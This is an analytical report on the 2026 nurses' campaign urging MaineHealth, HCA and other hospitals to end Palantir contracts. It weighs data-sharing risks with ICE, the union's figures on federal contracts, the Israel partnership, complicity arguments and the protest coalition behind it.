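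People can also take data out of a secure system. NPR reported that ICE sent Palantir the improper Medicaid file in a Teams chat. An audit log inside Palantir's platform would not track copies made elsewhere. EFF replied to Palantir that logs protect people only if somebody uses them to detect harm and then makes changes. EFF had asked Palantir what reports of misuse it had received and how it had responded, and Palantir gave no examples.

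Palantir usually replies that customers control their data. MaineHealth (2026), a customer, likewise says that Palantir does not "own or control" its data and that MaineHealth retains "full control" over access and use. This is a sound answer to the suspicion that Palantir takes patient records for its own use. It is less reassuring about government access, because a hospital that controls its records can release them, and a court can order it to.

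Outsiders can check only parts of this. They can read HHS's rules and Palantir's technical documentation, and sometimes they can obtain a public hospital's contract through a records request, as the American Friends Service Committee did in New York. Patients can ask a hospital for a list of certain disclosures of their records, and its contractors must keep the information needed for that list. Disclosures for national security don't have to be listed. Nobody outside the hospital and Palantir can see which Palantir engineers have accounts, what an installation is connected to or what its log contains.

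### One Medicaid patient, three routes

If a woman who has overstayed her visa has surgery for a burst appendix at Maine Medical Center in Portland, and emergency Medicaid pays for it, her details could reach the government in three ways.

The woman gives the state her address when she applies for insurance coverage. The hospital bills the state, and the state reports her enrolment and the claim to CMS, which keeps them in its national database. Since January 2026, except during the later pause, the court has let CMS give ICE the address of someone in her position, but not her medical records. She would not have had the court's protection in Texas, which did not join the lawsuit. Once ICE had her address, it could ask Palantir to help load it into ELITE.

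This route doesn't involve the hospital's Palantir software. If MaineHealth cancelled its contract, the hospital would still bill the state and the state would still report to CMS. The hospital could keep the claim out of the federal database only by treating her without billing Medicaid, and even then her address might already be there from her application.

**The hospital's own installation.** If Medicaid refused to pay for part of her stay and MaineHealth used its Palantir tool to contest the refusal, some of her records would probably enter the installation. MaineHealth has not said whether the tool handles Medicaid cases. The records could reach ICE if an employee of MaineHealth or Palantir copied them without permission, or if MaineHealth set up a link to the agency. Either would break the law unless a legal demand or another of HIPAA's exceptions applied.

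Cancelling the contract would close this route, provided that Palantir returned or destroyed the data it held. But this route has the least evidence of the three. Carelessness by an employee seems more plausible than a company plan, because Palantir would be risking prosecution and the rest of its hospital business to supply an address that ICE can get from CMS.

ICE could instead serve a subpoena on MaineHealth. The hospital could follow Peters's advice and refuse if no judge had signed it, but if a judge ordered disclosure, the hospital would have to comply or challenge the order. The woman's chart is in the hospital's main record system, so ICE could demand it even if the hospital had never dealt with Palantir.

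The government could send a demand for records to either the hospital or Palantir. A contractor has less freedom than a hospital to volunteer records, because it may disclose only what its contract permits or the law requires. But HHS's sample contract requires the contractor to report disclosures that the agreement does not provide for, and the agreement does provide for disclosures required by law. Under such a contract, Palantir might therefore have no duty to tell MaineHealth before obeying a court order. A hospital could fix this by adding a sentence that requires immediate notice of any government demand, but the nurses cannot find out whether MaineHealth's contract has one.

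Ending the contract would therefore remove one small, undocumented risk and leave ICE with one fewer company it could subpoena. It would not change the only route ICE is known to have used.

### Secrecy as a reason to refuse

National Nurses United says that neither HCA nor MaineHealth will disclose the extent of its work with Palantir or how it protects the data of patients and health workers. The union argues that this lack of disclosure makes it more important to drop the company, an argument that does not depend on proving a leak. On this view, the hospitals have to show that the arrangement is safe because only they have the documents.

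According to National Nurses United, MaineHealth turned down multiple requests from nurses for details of the contract before its letter of 13 July. In a public statement on 22 July, MaineHealth said the tool was limited to a single function and promised "strict safeguards" and compliance with HIPAA. The statement didn't specify which records go into the tool, whether Palantir may use data stripped of names, or who would be told about a subpoena.

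HCA, by contrast, says that Timpani uses no patient data. If that is right, the union's question about patients matters little for the scheduling tool. But 828newsNOW reported that the union also wants to know how Palantir's technology handles data about health workers, which HIPAA does little to protect. The Bureau of Justice Assistance lists employers among the bodies that the law's privacy rule does not cover. A scheduling system holds nurses' shifts and leave requests, which would show when a particular nurse is due at work. HCA's assurance about patient data does not address this information, which would concern an immigrant nurse worried about ICE more directly than anything in a patient's chart.

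The union is right that patients cannot judge a safeguard they have never seen. A hospital could publish the relevant clauses with little harm to itself, leaving out prices and details that might help a hacker. But hospitals seldom publish contracts with their other suppliers either, so if secrecy alone justified ending a contract, MaineHealth would have to drop much of its software, probably including its patient records system.

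Secrecy is a better reason to refuse a new contract than to end one that already benefits patients. A hospital considering Palantir can refuse to sign unless the terms are made public. At MaineHealth, Palantir's tool has already helped overturn denials of coverage, so the obvious first step would be to publish the terms and cancel if they were bad. The union wants the contract cancelled whatever its terms, because it also objects to Palantir's other work.

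### England, where the documents are public

England offers a rough test of what openness would achieve. NHS England, which runs the country's public health service, hired Palantir to build the Federated Data Platform, a system that joins records for hospitals. NHS England has published the rules for handling information, descriptions of the platform's products and an assessment of the data-protection risks.

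Medact (2026), an organisation of health workers that opposes the contract, sent Palantir its criticisms and published the company's replies with its own answers. Palantir wrote that it processes data only on the NHS's instructions, that separate organisations do not share data through the platform, and that it does not use customers' data to develop products. It also confirmed that its engineers can access NHS data when the NHS directs them to, for work such as setting up data connections or product support. Nurses in Maine have no comparable answer about which Palantir staff can see their patients' records.

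Medact accepted that no such sharing was going on. It fears that a present or future government could use the platform for other purposes, and believes Palantir's software would make that easier. An audit log can't resolve this concern, because a government that changed the rules would have permission to use the system that way.

Publishing the risk assessment also exposed an error in it about who had access to the data, and members of Parliament questioned officials about the error in June 2026. The minister called the correction a "clarification of who has access", Healthcare Leader reported. Ayub Bhayat, NHS England's director of data, acknowledged that the organisation was auditing its own work, though through a separate team. A similar error in an American hospital's paperwork could go unnoticed for years because the paperwork is private.

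But openness did not persuade the critics. In March a coalition of rights groups, patients and unions emailed every hospital in England and asked it to disobey an instruction to use the platform, according to The BMJ's *Coalition urges NHS organisations to refuse to use controversial tech giant's software* (2026). Amnesty International UK's *Hospitals urged to reject Palantir software* calls for NHS England to end the contract at its review in February 2027, mainly because of Palantir's work for Israel and for American immigration enforcement. If MaineHealth published everything, the nurses would be better informed but would probably still make the same demand.

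### Patients who stay away

Fear of a leak can harm patients even if no leak happens. The best evidence is a survey by the health research group KFF and the New York Times. It covered a nationally representative sample of 1,805 immigrants between 28 August and 20 October 2025, according to Particle.news' *KFF/NYT Poll Finds Immigrant Fear and Hardship Rising Under Trump's Second Term*. The sample included naturalized citizens, lawful residents and people KFF classed as likely undocumented.

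KFF found that 51 per cent of the immigrants, and 78 per cent of those likely to be undocumented, were somewhat or very concerned that health care providers would share information about immigration status with enforcement officials. It also found that 14 per cent of all the immigrants, and 48 per cent of those likely to be undocumented, had avoided seeking medical care since January 2025 because they worried about drawing attention to someone's immigration status.

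Common Dreams, citing the same research, reported that nearly a third of immigrant parents, and 43 per cent of undocumented parents, had delayed or avoided medical appointments for their children. The share of immigrant adults who skipped or delayed care rose from 22 per cent in 2023 to 29 per cent in 2025, though that figure includes people who did so for other reasons.

These numbers support the nurses' claim that immigration enforcement keeps patients from care. They don't show how much of the harm comes from data-sharing, since patients may also stay away because agents might be waiting outside the hospital. Palantir's share is even harder to identify. The survey ended about three months before the press described ELITE and the nurses began their national campaign, so few respondents could have been thinking of a hospital's software supplier. But the Medicaid transfers were already public.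 KFF thinks they probably increased the fear, and the states suing over them told the court that each new violation made it harder to reassure patients.

Clinics see the same worry among their patients. WBHM's *Medicaid can share data with ICE* describes a patient who came to the Venice Family Clinic in Los Angeles despite the risk because she needed her medication. Of the clinic's 45,000 patients, 80 per cent rely on Medicaid. Andrew Cohen, a lawyer at Health Law Advocates in Massachusetts, says in the same article that the federal government probably already has the details of people enrolled in Medicaid, so staying enrolled may add no risk, although this may not be true for everyone.

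Cohen's point matters for what nurses tell their patients. A woman who hears that her hospital's software sends data to ICE may stay home, but if she is already on Medicaid, staying home will not remove her address from the federal database.

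## Military and federal contracts, and the charge of complicity

The union wants hospitals to drop Palantir because of the company's government work, even if the software works well and the records are safe. To show the scale of that work, National Nurses United listed four sums in its August release: $2.5 billion in federal funding from 2009 to 2025, a $10 billion defence agreement, a $30 million contract for a system to identify immigrants for deportation, and a $1 billion agreement with DHS, the department that includes ICE. All four refer to real contracts or payments, but they can't be added together because two are ceilings on what agencies may spend over several years.

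| The union's figure | Customer and purpose | Term | What the figure is | Committed so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.5 billion | All federal agencies | 2009 to 2025 | Money received, probably too low | Not applicable |
| $10 billion | Army and other defence agencies, for Palantir's commercial software | Up to 10 years, to July 2035 | Ceiling | $414.1 million by about the end of 2025 |
| $30 million | ICE, for the ImmigrationOS system | From April 2025, with a prototype due by late September | Value of an award | All of it |
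| $1 billion | DHS, for software licences, maintenance and installation | 5 years, to February 2031 | Ceiling | $104.9 million by 28 May 2026 |

### What the four sums measure

The $2.5 billion figure is almost certainly too low. Palantir's revenue from the US government was $426 million in the second quarter of 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025), $486 million in the third (Gerut, *Palantir’s revenue rises 96% to $2.3 billion*, 2026) and $570 million in the fourth (TechCentral.ie, *Strong AI demand drives Palantir to a record quarter*, 2026). Those nine months total almost $1.5 billion, so a $2.5 billion total would leave only about $1 billion for the previous sixteen years.

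The union doesn't explain its figure, which may count only contracts that agencies signed directly with Palantir and miss money that reached the company through resellers and other contractors. Such deals were common. Only 15 of the 75 Palantir contracts that the Army merged in 2025 were prime contracts. The union therefore probably understated how much Palantir has earned from the government.

The $10 billion is the ceiling of that merged Army agreement, signed on 31 July 2025. U.S. Army (2025) called this "the maximum potential value of the contract, not any specific obligations or commitments". Because the agreement replaced existing contracts, part of any spending under it continues purchases the Pentagon was already making. Palantir was the only bidder, according to *Contracts For Aug. 1, 2025* (2025), a daily list from the Department of War, which the Trump administration renamed from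 the Department of Defense.

How much of the ceiling the Pentagon will use is uncertain. Federal Compass' *CONSOLIDATED ENTERPRISE AGREEMENT FOR PALANTIR USG INC'S COMMERCIAL SOLUTIONS* reports $414.1 million in commitments. The total is undated, but the latest order listed is from 30 December 2025, five months into the agreement. The Pentagon had therefore committed about 4 per cent of the ceiling in the first 4 per cent of the term. At that pace it would spend nearly all of the $10 billion, although one order made up more than half the total. The union didn't describe its figure as a ceiling, but the figure could still prove a reasonable forecast.

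The $30 million went to build the Immigration Lifecycle Operating System, or ImmigrationOS. In its public notice, *Investigative Case Management* (2025), ICE asked for help choosing whom to arrest first, near real-time tracking of people who leave the country on their own, and faster deportation logistics. Its stated priorities were members of international criminal groups, violent criminals and people who had overstayed visas. The union's description of ImmigrationOS as a system to identify immigrants for deportation is fair, though ICE didn't mention AI in the notice.

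ICE gave Palantir the ImmigrationOS work on 11 April 2025 without competitive bidding, citing an "urgent and compelling need" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). It did so by changing an existing order, probably part of the 2022 DHS contract that Truthout's *Organizers Are Demanding Palantir Drop Contracts With ICE and Israeli Military* values at $96 million. In September it made another award to keep the system running, according to ExecutiveGov's *Palantir Lands ICE Contract for ImmigrationOS Support* (2025). This appears to be the $29,898,236 award in OrangeSlices' *DHS ICE awards $30M Immigration Lifecycle Operating System (ImmigrationOS) sole source support*. If so, ICE committed about $30 million to ImmigrationOS twice in 2025, and the union counted only one of those commitments.

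DHS signed the $1 billion agreement in February 2026 so that its agencies could buy Palantir's software without running a separate competition each time. SiliconANGLE's *DHS awards Palantir up to $1B to deploy AI and data analytics* (2026) explains that the agencies pay through individual orders rather than up front. By 28 May DHS had committed $104.9 million, and its existing orders could grow to $186.2 million, according to HigherGov (2026), a website that compiles federal contract records. DHS also includes the disaster agency FEMA and the Coast Guard, so some of the money may be unrelated to immigration.

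### The claim about sharing data across agencies

Only the Army and other parts of the Defense Department can buy software under the $10 billion agreement. The union wrote that the Pentagon would use it "to share data across federal agencies, enabling unprecedented surveillance power", but that isn't the agreement's purpose. Civilian departments have their own deals. DHS has the one from February, and the State Department has had one with a $410 million ceiling since September 2025, according to HigherGov.

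The orders are for military systems, and the largest is for the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources to help commanders find and choose targets. By March 2026 the Pentagon had committed $270 million to that order, according to federal spending data republished by Voidly (2026). Another order, for $68.9 million, pays for Vantage, the Army's data analysis platform, according to a separate Voidly record. Both systems join data from different databases, but neither order provides for the combining of Americans' tax, health and immigration files that the union's sentence suggests.

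Other projects provide better evidence of that kind of sharing. ICE's ELITE application takes addresses from the federal health department. Truthout also reports that Palantir agreed to help the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led, link tax records with other government data. The union's worry about surveillance was reasonable, but it cited the wrong contract and so gave the impression that the federal government had set aside $10 billion for surveillance.

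National Nurses United had already made the mistake in April, when it used the same four sums in its press release announcing the protest against HCA in Nashville. The August release kept the phrase "Last July" for the agreement of July 2025, which was by then 13 months old.

### The partnership with Israel's defence ministry

Palantir and Israel's defence ministry agreed on a "strategic partnership" in January 2024, three months into the war in Gaza. Palantir confirmed at the time that its technology would support Israel's war effort. The union is therefore correct that the partnership exists, and Palantir doesn't dispute this. How the Israeli armed forces use the software is much less clear.

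The most serious allegation is that Palantir supplied technology for the Israeli military's targeting. The military has used systems called Lavender and Gospel to list people and buildings to bomb, and another, Where's Daddy, to alert it when a target has gone home to his family. Truthout reports that Francesca Albanese, an independent expert appointed by the UN as special rapporteur on the Palestinian territories, found "reasonable grounds" to believe that Palantir had supplied predictive policing technology, basic defence infrastructure and the AI platform behind these systems. Reasonable grounds are enough to justify an investigation but fall well short of proof.

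Palantir denies any part in Lavender or Gospel, and says both existed before the partnership and are independent of it. If that is true, it answers the charge that Palantir built the lists. It leaves open what the company has supplied since January 2024, and whether Israeli officers use its platform to combine intelligence that later helps them choose a target. Only Israel and Palantir have the records that could settle these questions, and both have reasons to keep them secret.

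The union was more careful than some of its allies. It described the partnership and cited bodies that have called Israel's campaign a genocide, including Israeli human rights organisations and a UN special committee. Israel rejects that description. The union also wrote that more than 1,500 health workers had died in Gaza, which helps explain why nurses in particular care about the issue. But in the same release, fatima mohammadi (the lower case is intentional) of the US Campaign for Palestinian Rights went beyond the public evidence by saying that Palantir's technology was "targeting Palestinians in Gaza for assassination".

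### How buying software could make a hospital complicit

Kenny Morris of the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker peace group, said in the union's release that Palantir "makes money by enabling mass violence" and so has no place in hospitals. This argument depends on three premises: that Palantir's government work does serious wrong, that a hospital helps with that work by being a customer, and that hospitals shouldn't do so. People can accept any one of them and reject the others.

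The charge of serious wrong has to be about particular customers and what they do, because it could not sensibly apply to all of Palantir's government work. Ryan Taylor, the company's chief revenue officer, told investors in November 2026 that the Federal Aviation Administration, for instance, uses its software for safety analysis that would otherwise need hundreds of people.

The evidence about ICE is fairly strong. NPR reported that the agency sent Palantir Medicaid data that it should never have had. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Palantir Is Profiting from Trump's Ravenous Appetite for Deportations* (2025) criticises the company for deepening its work with ICE while the administration was "trampling due process". About a dozen former employees condemned Palantir's government work in a public letter. That is very few for a company of 4,000, but Michigan Public (2025)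 noted that Palantir asks most people who leave to sign agreements not to disparage it, and that many still own its shares.

Someone who thinks governments may deport people can still object to how ICE does it, using lawful residents' data from a health programme and raiding whole neighbourhoods. The charge of complicity over Gaza depends on two further claims, that Israel's conduct of the war is gravely wrong and that Palantir's software contributes to it. Many people accept the first, but there is little public evidence for the second beyond the partnership itself.

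### What a hospital's money adds

Palantir now earns about as much from businesses as from governments, so the union's allies can fairly say that private customers matter as much to the company as the state does. In the third quarter of 2026 it earned $1.168 billion from commercial customers and $1.146 billion from governments, according to 金融界's *Palantir(PLTR.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a report on the company's call with investors. In the United States, commercial revenue exceeded government revenue for the first time, at $984 million compared with $953 million.

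The two categories don't separate harmless work from harmful work, however. L3Harris, an arms manufacturer, was among the customers Taylor praised, while England's health service is a public body and presumably counts as a government customer. Israel's payments, whatever their size, are part of the $192 million that all foreign governments paid in the quarter, about 8 per cent of the total.

Any single hospital pays very little by comparison. Palantir's 686 commercial customers in the United States were paying an average of about $5.7 million a year at the third quarter's rate, though HCA may pay much more and a small hospital much less. That average is less than 0.1 per cent of the $8.53 billion the company expected to earn in 2026. Taylor says in 6ix's *Palantir Technologies (NASDAQ:PLTR) Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that Palantir's 20 largest customers paid an average of $146 million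 each over the previous 12 months.

ICE also pays for its own software. If MaineHealth cancelled its contract, Palantir would still get the same money from ICE for running ELITE and have the same reason to run it. The company held $10.4 billion in cash and US government bonds at the end of September, so it wouldn't need a hospital's money to keep ICE as a customer. The revenue argument therefore fails as a claim about the consequences of one hospital acting alone.

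Leaving would put more pressure on Palantir if many hospitals did it together. If all those with Palantir contracts left, along with the universities, pension funds and cities that the campaign is also pressing, the company might have to decide whether its work for ICE was worth losing them. A nurse could reasonably say that somebody has to go first. But this depends on other institutions following, and the number of Palantir's American commercial customers grew by 29 per cent in the year to September 2026, which included the nurses' protests.

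Others hold that the amount doesn't matter, because a hospital shouldn't do business with a company that takes part in grave wrongs. A person might likewise refuse to buy from a firm that uses forced labour, even knowing that one purchase changes nothing. Jonathan Westin of the Climate Organizing Hub, a Brooklyn group, made a more specific argument about New York's public hospitals, telling The Intercept: "Palantir is targeting the exact patients that NYCHH is looking to serve." A hospital that treats many immigrants has a special reason to avoid a company that helps to find them, whatever it pays the company. This is the most persuasive form of the complicity argument, because it is based on the hospital's own purpose and doesn't depend on guesses about Palantir's finances.

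### Experience and a good name

Hospitals may help Palantir more by helping it improve its software than by paying for it. The Army and DHS agreements are both for commercial software, broadly the same products the company sells to businesses. SiliconANGLE expected DHS to use Foundry, the platform on which hospitals build their applications. If engineers find a better way to link messy records at a hospital, they can build it into Foundry for government customers to use too.

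That is different from taking patients' data, which Palantir says it doesn't use to develop its products. It is hard to measure because Palantir's engineers also learn from airlines, banks and factories, and a feature that helps a hospital forecast its empty beds may be of no use to ICE. The argument is stronger for hospitals that develop new tools with Palantir, as HCA did with Timpani, than for those that buy finished ones.

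Palantir values its hospital work for the good it does the company's reputation. On the November call, Taylor said that Tampa General Hospital was using Palantir's AI to keep sensitive data on the hospital's premises, and that together they had improved a model's performance by 7 per cent. He then turned to the government business and an Army order for eight TITAN systems, truck-mounted stations that help soldiers find distant targets. Shyam Sankar, the technology chief, spoke of software agents monitoring every patient in an intensive care unit for early signs of sepsis. Gerut quotes a letter to investors in which Alex Karp, the chief executive, lists hospitals among the industries that AI will remake.

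Palantir looks more useful and less alarming to investors, recruits and the public when it can discuss its work on sepsis alongside its work on military targeting. A hospital could keep its contract but withdraw much of this help to Palantir's image by refusing to appear in videos, at conferences or on earnings calls. One such video is about MaineHealth's work. The nurses could win a ban on publicity more easily than a cancellation, though a ban wouldn't satisfy those who object to any dealings with the company.

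### Other suppliers and lawful customers

Hospitals would have few suppliers left if serving the military disqualified a company. Oracle, which sells electronic patient record systems to many American hospitals, signed a defence agreement in July 2026 worth almost $7 billion over up to 10 years. The agreement also covers the intelligence agencies and the Coast Guard, according to the Department of War's *DOW Awards a Nearly $7 Billion Oracle Agreement* (2026). Microsoft, whose products hospitals use every day, held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in its cloud, including recordings of Palestinians' phone calls, according to +972 Magazine reporting cited by Truthout.

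Some critics, such as the Microsoft workers in No Azure for Apartheid, accept the comparison and campaign against both companies. Others reply that Palantir is closer to the harm because it builds tools for particular operations, while Oracle's agreement is largely for database software that the department runs on its own computers. This argument works for ELITE and ImmigrationOS but is weaker for Gaza, where Microsoft's storage of intercepted calls is better documented than anything Palantir has supplied. A campaign can choose one target for practical reasons without being hypocritical, but then it should present Palantir as a place to start and not as uniquely guilty.

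Palantir defends its government work by saying that it serves elected governments within the law, and that voters and courts, not software companies, should decide policy. This defence has some merit, because a country where engineers choose which laws the state can enforce isn't obviously freer. The company's work with ICE also isn't a favour to one party. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, the Obama administration gave Palantir a $41 million contract in 2014 to provide the agency with a case management system.

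The defence has limits. Lawful work can still be wrong, and in the Medicaid case the government went beyond what a court allowed. Many of the people worst affected also had no vote, since undocumented immigrants can't vote in American elections and civilians in Gaza can't vote in Israeli ones. Palantir doesn't have to bid for a contract just because it is legal. Hospitals are equally free not to buy from Palantir, and one that declines doesn't overrule the voters any more than Palantir would by declining to work for ICE.

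Amnesty International UK argues more broadly that the values of England's health service "cannot stop at the ward door" and must extend to every contract. Few hospital managers would disagree in principle, but those values include care for patients. If MaineHealth gave up its tool for contesting insurers' refusals without a replacement, some patients would face a bill or go without treatment, and ICE would carry on as before.

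How much weight this deserves depends on the software. A hospital that has yet to sign can choose another supplier with little harm to anyone. Dropping Timpani would mostly affect managers and the nurses who want it gone. If a tool wins money back for patients, it would be sensible to find and test a substitute first, then switch when the contract comes up for renewal. The nurses' demand that hospitals cut ties "immediately" doesn't allow for these differences or for time to test a substitute.

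### Palantir's contracts and the cuts to Medicaid

The union also contrasted Palantir's contracts with H.R. 1, the 2025 budget law that cut Medicaid and raised spending on immigration enforcement. It wrote that the law took more than $1 trillion from Medicaid and Medicare, the public insurance for older people, and put more than 600 hospitals at risk of closing or losing services. Before the protests, National Nurses United had written that the $1 trillion came from Medicaid and Affordable Care Act subsidies for private insurance. The union didn't explain why it later named Medicare instead of the subsidies.

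Palantir's contracts are tiny next to cuts of that size. Estimates of this kind usually cover ten years, so $1 trillion is about $100 billion a year. If DHS spends up to the ceiling of its agreement, it will pay Palantir $0.2 billion a year, or 0.2 per cent of the cuts. The Army agreement would add another 1 per cent. At the rate of the third quarter of 2026, the US government pays Palantir about $3.8 billion a year in total, which is less than 4 per cent of the cuts.

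Cancelling the contracts wouldn't send that money to Medicaid. Congress funds the departments separately, and DHS would probably buy other software. Jamie Brown, the union's president, calls for public resources to benefit working people and not billionaires. The contracts are an example of what the government values, but they aren't where the money for health care went.

In her other comparison, which does not involve Palantir, Brown said in National Nurses United's August release that the government's spending on ICE detention would pay for the care of 12 million or more children each year. The union gave neither the amount spent on detention nor the cost of covering a child, so checking the claim requires working out both figures.

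H.R. 1 set aside $45 billion for immigration detention, available until September 2029, or about $11 billion a year over roughly four years. If a child's health care costs $3,000 a year, a plausible figure for Medicaid, that would cover between 3 and 4 million children. Adding ICE's ordinary budget would raise the number, though probably not to 12 million, which would take $36 billion a year. The union may have reached 12 million by dividing the whole $45 billion by the cost of one year's coverage, which would give $3,750 per child for a single year.

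Even 3 million children is a large enough number to support Brown's point about priorities. On the same assumption, the money in the DHS agreement with Palantir would cover about 67,000 children. The union's budget argument is therefore mainly with Congress, which wrote H.R. 1, and hospitals can do little about the budget by changing their software. A hospital that is losing Medicaid income will also find it harder to give up a tool it uses to collect what private insurers owe.

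## The coalition, its demands and their results

By the time the nurses blocked streets in August 2026, other groups had been protesting outside Palantir's offices for more than a year. Those protesters were already using "Purge Palantir", the slogan on the nurses' banners. The union brought hospital workers into the campaign and gained allies who cared more about deportation or Gaza than about nurses' shifts.

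### From No Tech for ICE to Purge Palantir

Two organisers, Jeff and Kay, told Vorkul that the campaign grew out of No Tech for ICE, which began during Donald Trump's first term. Advocates had noticed that ICE could find people it would previously have missed, and they traced the change to data brokers and technology companies. No Tech for ICE targeted Google and Amazon as well as Palantir. According to the organisers, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said at the time that the company would help agents in offices but not the ones who pick people up for deportation. They say Palantir abandoned that distinction in Trump's second term, which helped prompt a campaign against Palantir in particular.

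The first protests mostly hurt Palantir's reputation among potential hires. In August 2019 the Grace Hopper Celebration, the largest conference for women in computing, dropped the company as a sponsor after a petition with 200 signatures. The American Friends Service Committee (AFSC), the Quaker peace group, includes the decision in *Purge Palantir*, its running list of the movement's "wins".

In July 2025 activists protested against Palantir in five cities in the same week. Davis Vanguard's *Protests Target Palantir’s and Thiel’s Role in ICE Deportations and Military Targeting* reports roughly 200 people at the company's offices in Palo Alto, more than 100 in Seattle, more than 60 in New York, dozens in Denver and 22 in Washington. The New York protesters blocked the office doors with a banner reading "Purge Palantir. Stop the Kill Chain", Truthout reported, and police arrested four people.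 Davis Vanguard mentions veterans, teachers and parents in the crowds but no nurses, and the speakers it quotes talked about deportation, Gaza and surveillance, not hospitals. Our Revolution, a progressive group, joined labour and immigrant-rights organisations in a second round of protests on the weekend of 22 August 2025.

The longest local campaign was in Denver, where Palantir then had its headquarters. Activists held at least 28 protests there over 44 weeks, often at unpredictable times, and also pressed the company's landlord and neighbours, according to City Journal, the magazine of the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank that opposes the campaign. City Journal wrote that the activists "forced" Palantir to move to the Miami area. AFSC's *Palantir moves From Denver to Miami After mounting public pressure* also linked the move to the campaign. Both have reasons to make the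 activists look powerful, since AFSC wants more people to join them and City Journal wants the Justice Department to look at them more closely. Reta reported that both protests and legislative challenges had prompted the move. The protests were therefore probably one cause among others, and Palantir kept its government contracts after moving.

AFSC did not found the campaign either. In *What is Palantir?* it says it joined a collective of immigrant-rights groups, Palestine solidarity organisations, environmental groups and unions. Its main contribution was research. On 11 February 2026 it published a map of institutions, investors and politicians with ties to Palantir, which it announced in *New map reveals Palantir ties with health systems and universities* (2026). Nurses could use the map to find out whether a local hospital was a customer without waiting for managers to tell them.

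National Nurses United held its vigil near Palantir's Palo Alto offices six days before AFSC released the map, so the map did not bring the nurses into the campaign. By May Day the nurses and the campaign were working together. O'Brien reports in *Nurses Protest Palantir's Sweeping Attacks on Working People Across the Globe* that nurses in Portland launched a petition to MaineHealth with AFSC and Purge Palantir. The union had its own disputes with HCA and MaineHealth, and the campaign had a slogan, research and experience of protesting against Palantir.

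### What the allies wanted

National Nurses United's release after the August protests included statements from five national organisations. All five wanted hospitals to drop Palantir, but for most of them hospitals were one of many targets.

AFSC made the broadest demands. Kenny Morris, its campaigns strategist, wanted Palantir out of hospitals, utilities, investments and government. Mijente, a Latino organising group, was mainly concerned with immigrants. Cathy Carrillo, one of its organisers, warned that Palantir was trying to extend surveillance and AI from immigrant communities into every other sector. Mijente has also worked to stop the company recruiting students. AFSC, Mijente and Jewish Voice for Peace sponsored a workshop that covered this effort.

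Gaza was the central issue for Jewish Voice for Peace and the US Campaign for Palestinian Rights, although both also mentioned immigration and hospitals. Dani Noble of Jewish Voice for Peace said that Palantir was "designed to control and to harm". That description hardly fits a tool for contesting insurers' refusals to pay. CodePink linked the war in Gaza to the cost of health care. Olivia DiNucci, its Washington organiser, listed Medicare for All, a proposal for universal public health insurance, alongside ending deportations and the war.

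At the city rallies, union speakers tended to talk about their own workplaces. Theo Clifford leads a United Electrical Workers (UE) local that represents graduate workers at Northwestern University, nearly a third of whom are not US citizens. Clifford told the Chicago rally that a deal between Northwestern and the federal government had "tightened the noose of surveillance" on them, UE reported. April Ma, from another UE local, spoke in Washington about money going to prisons and surveillance at the expense of marginalised patients.

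Two people who joined the rally gave reasons that did not depend on Timpani. Vicky Kurzydlo, recording secretary of the Chicago Teachers Union, objected to Palantir mining people's data to track down immigrants and wanted pension money to support education and health care. Pastor Worthington of Arise, a faith-based labour organisation, told Harrison that his faith required him to fight "dehumanization in this country and in Palestine".

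The nurses' partners in Asheville included the Western North Carolina labour council, Just Economics, the Southern Workers Assembly and a patients' group. According to Cardinal & Pine, their representatives spoke about Gaza and the danger that Palantir's technology would speed up the replacement of workers by AI. City council candidate Jeffrey Burroughs compared the protest to local opposition to Flock Safety, which sells surveillance cameras, and spoke about the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches.

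These groups could all chant "Palantir out", but different concessions would satisfy them. If HCA replaced Timpani with another company's scheduler, AFSC and Mijente would win, but nurses might still work short-staffed shifts. If HCA kept Timpani but hired more nurses and let local managers change the schedule, many nurses would get what they wanted most without meeting any of the peace groups' demands. If Palantir stopped working for ICE, that would resolve Mijente's main complaint, but the Palestinian-rights groups would still object to Palantir's partnership with Israel's defence ministry. The coalition has avoided these disagreements so far because neither Palantir nor HCA has offered a compromise.

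### What a broad coalition gains and risks

The nurses got speakers, research and larger crowds from their allies, who gained the support of a trusted profession. It is less clear whether the groups attend one another's protests. At the nurses' rally in Chicago, Husam Marajda of the Palestinian Community Network invited everyone to a protest on 28 September at the state's pension board. Lamkin (2026) reports in *Illinois pension board hit with protest demanding divestment* that close to 100 people came. The organisations Lamkin names include an anti-war committee, the Democratic Socialists of America and the Green Party, but not the nurses' or teachers' unions. Some nurses may have gone as individuals.

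A vote in Cambridge, Massachusetts, suggests that Gaza divides even sympathetic people. In October 2026 two councillors proposed that the city divest from companies on an AFSC list of those contributing to "genocide, apartheid, and occupation". The council passed the order by five votes to four, and only after an amendment replaced AFSC's list with five named companies, including Palantir (Harvard Crimson, *Cambridge City Council Narrowly Votes to Divest from Companies Tied to Israel*, 2026). *‘Genocide’ and ‘apartheid’* (Edelson, 2026) reports that the council also rejected a wider boycott covering city contracts, amid concerns about antisemitism and public services. Cambridge is among the most left-wing cities in the country, so a hospital board elsewhere would probably be harder to persuade with the same argument.

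Immigration has been an easier argument to make to Democrats than the war in Gaza. Several members of Congress who gave up Palantir money sent it to immigrant-rights groups, and none of the statements AFSC quotes from them mentions Gaza. One of them, Ritchie Torres of New York, is a prominent supporter of Israel and probably would not have responded to a campaign about the war.

The organisers hope that opposition to surveillance will appeal to conservatives too. María Asunción Bilbao, AFSC's campaign coordinator in Florida, told Reta that how much information the government collects is "a bipartisan issue". Jeff and Kay said that Republican candidates in Florida and elsewhere had spoken out against Palantir, though every member of Congress on AFSC's list who refused or gave away Palantir money is a Democrat.

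City Journal argues instead that the campaign is part of a long-term far-left strategy rather than spontaneous. It focuses on the Freedom Road Socialist Organization, whose members, it says, lead anti-war groups with neutral-sounding names. The article does not mention the nurses, but they are indirectly linked to these groups through Mijente and Jewish Voice for Peace, which protested against Palantir in Florida with one of the anti-war committees. That joint protest does not show that the committee runs the nurses' campaign, and the nurses were complaining about HCA's staffing before they began campaigning against Palantir. Even so, a hospital could use the politics of the union's allies as a reason to ignore complaints about unsafe shifts.

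A good poll of nurses or patients would help settle how much support the union gains or loses. When asked what the average American thinks of Palantir, the organisers told Vorkul it was "hard to say with certainty" and that many people still didn't know what the company was.

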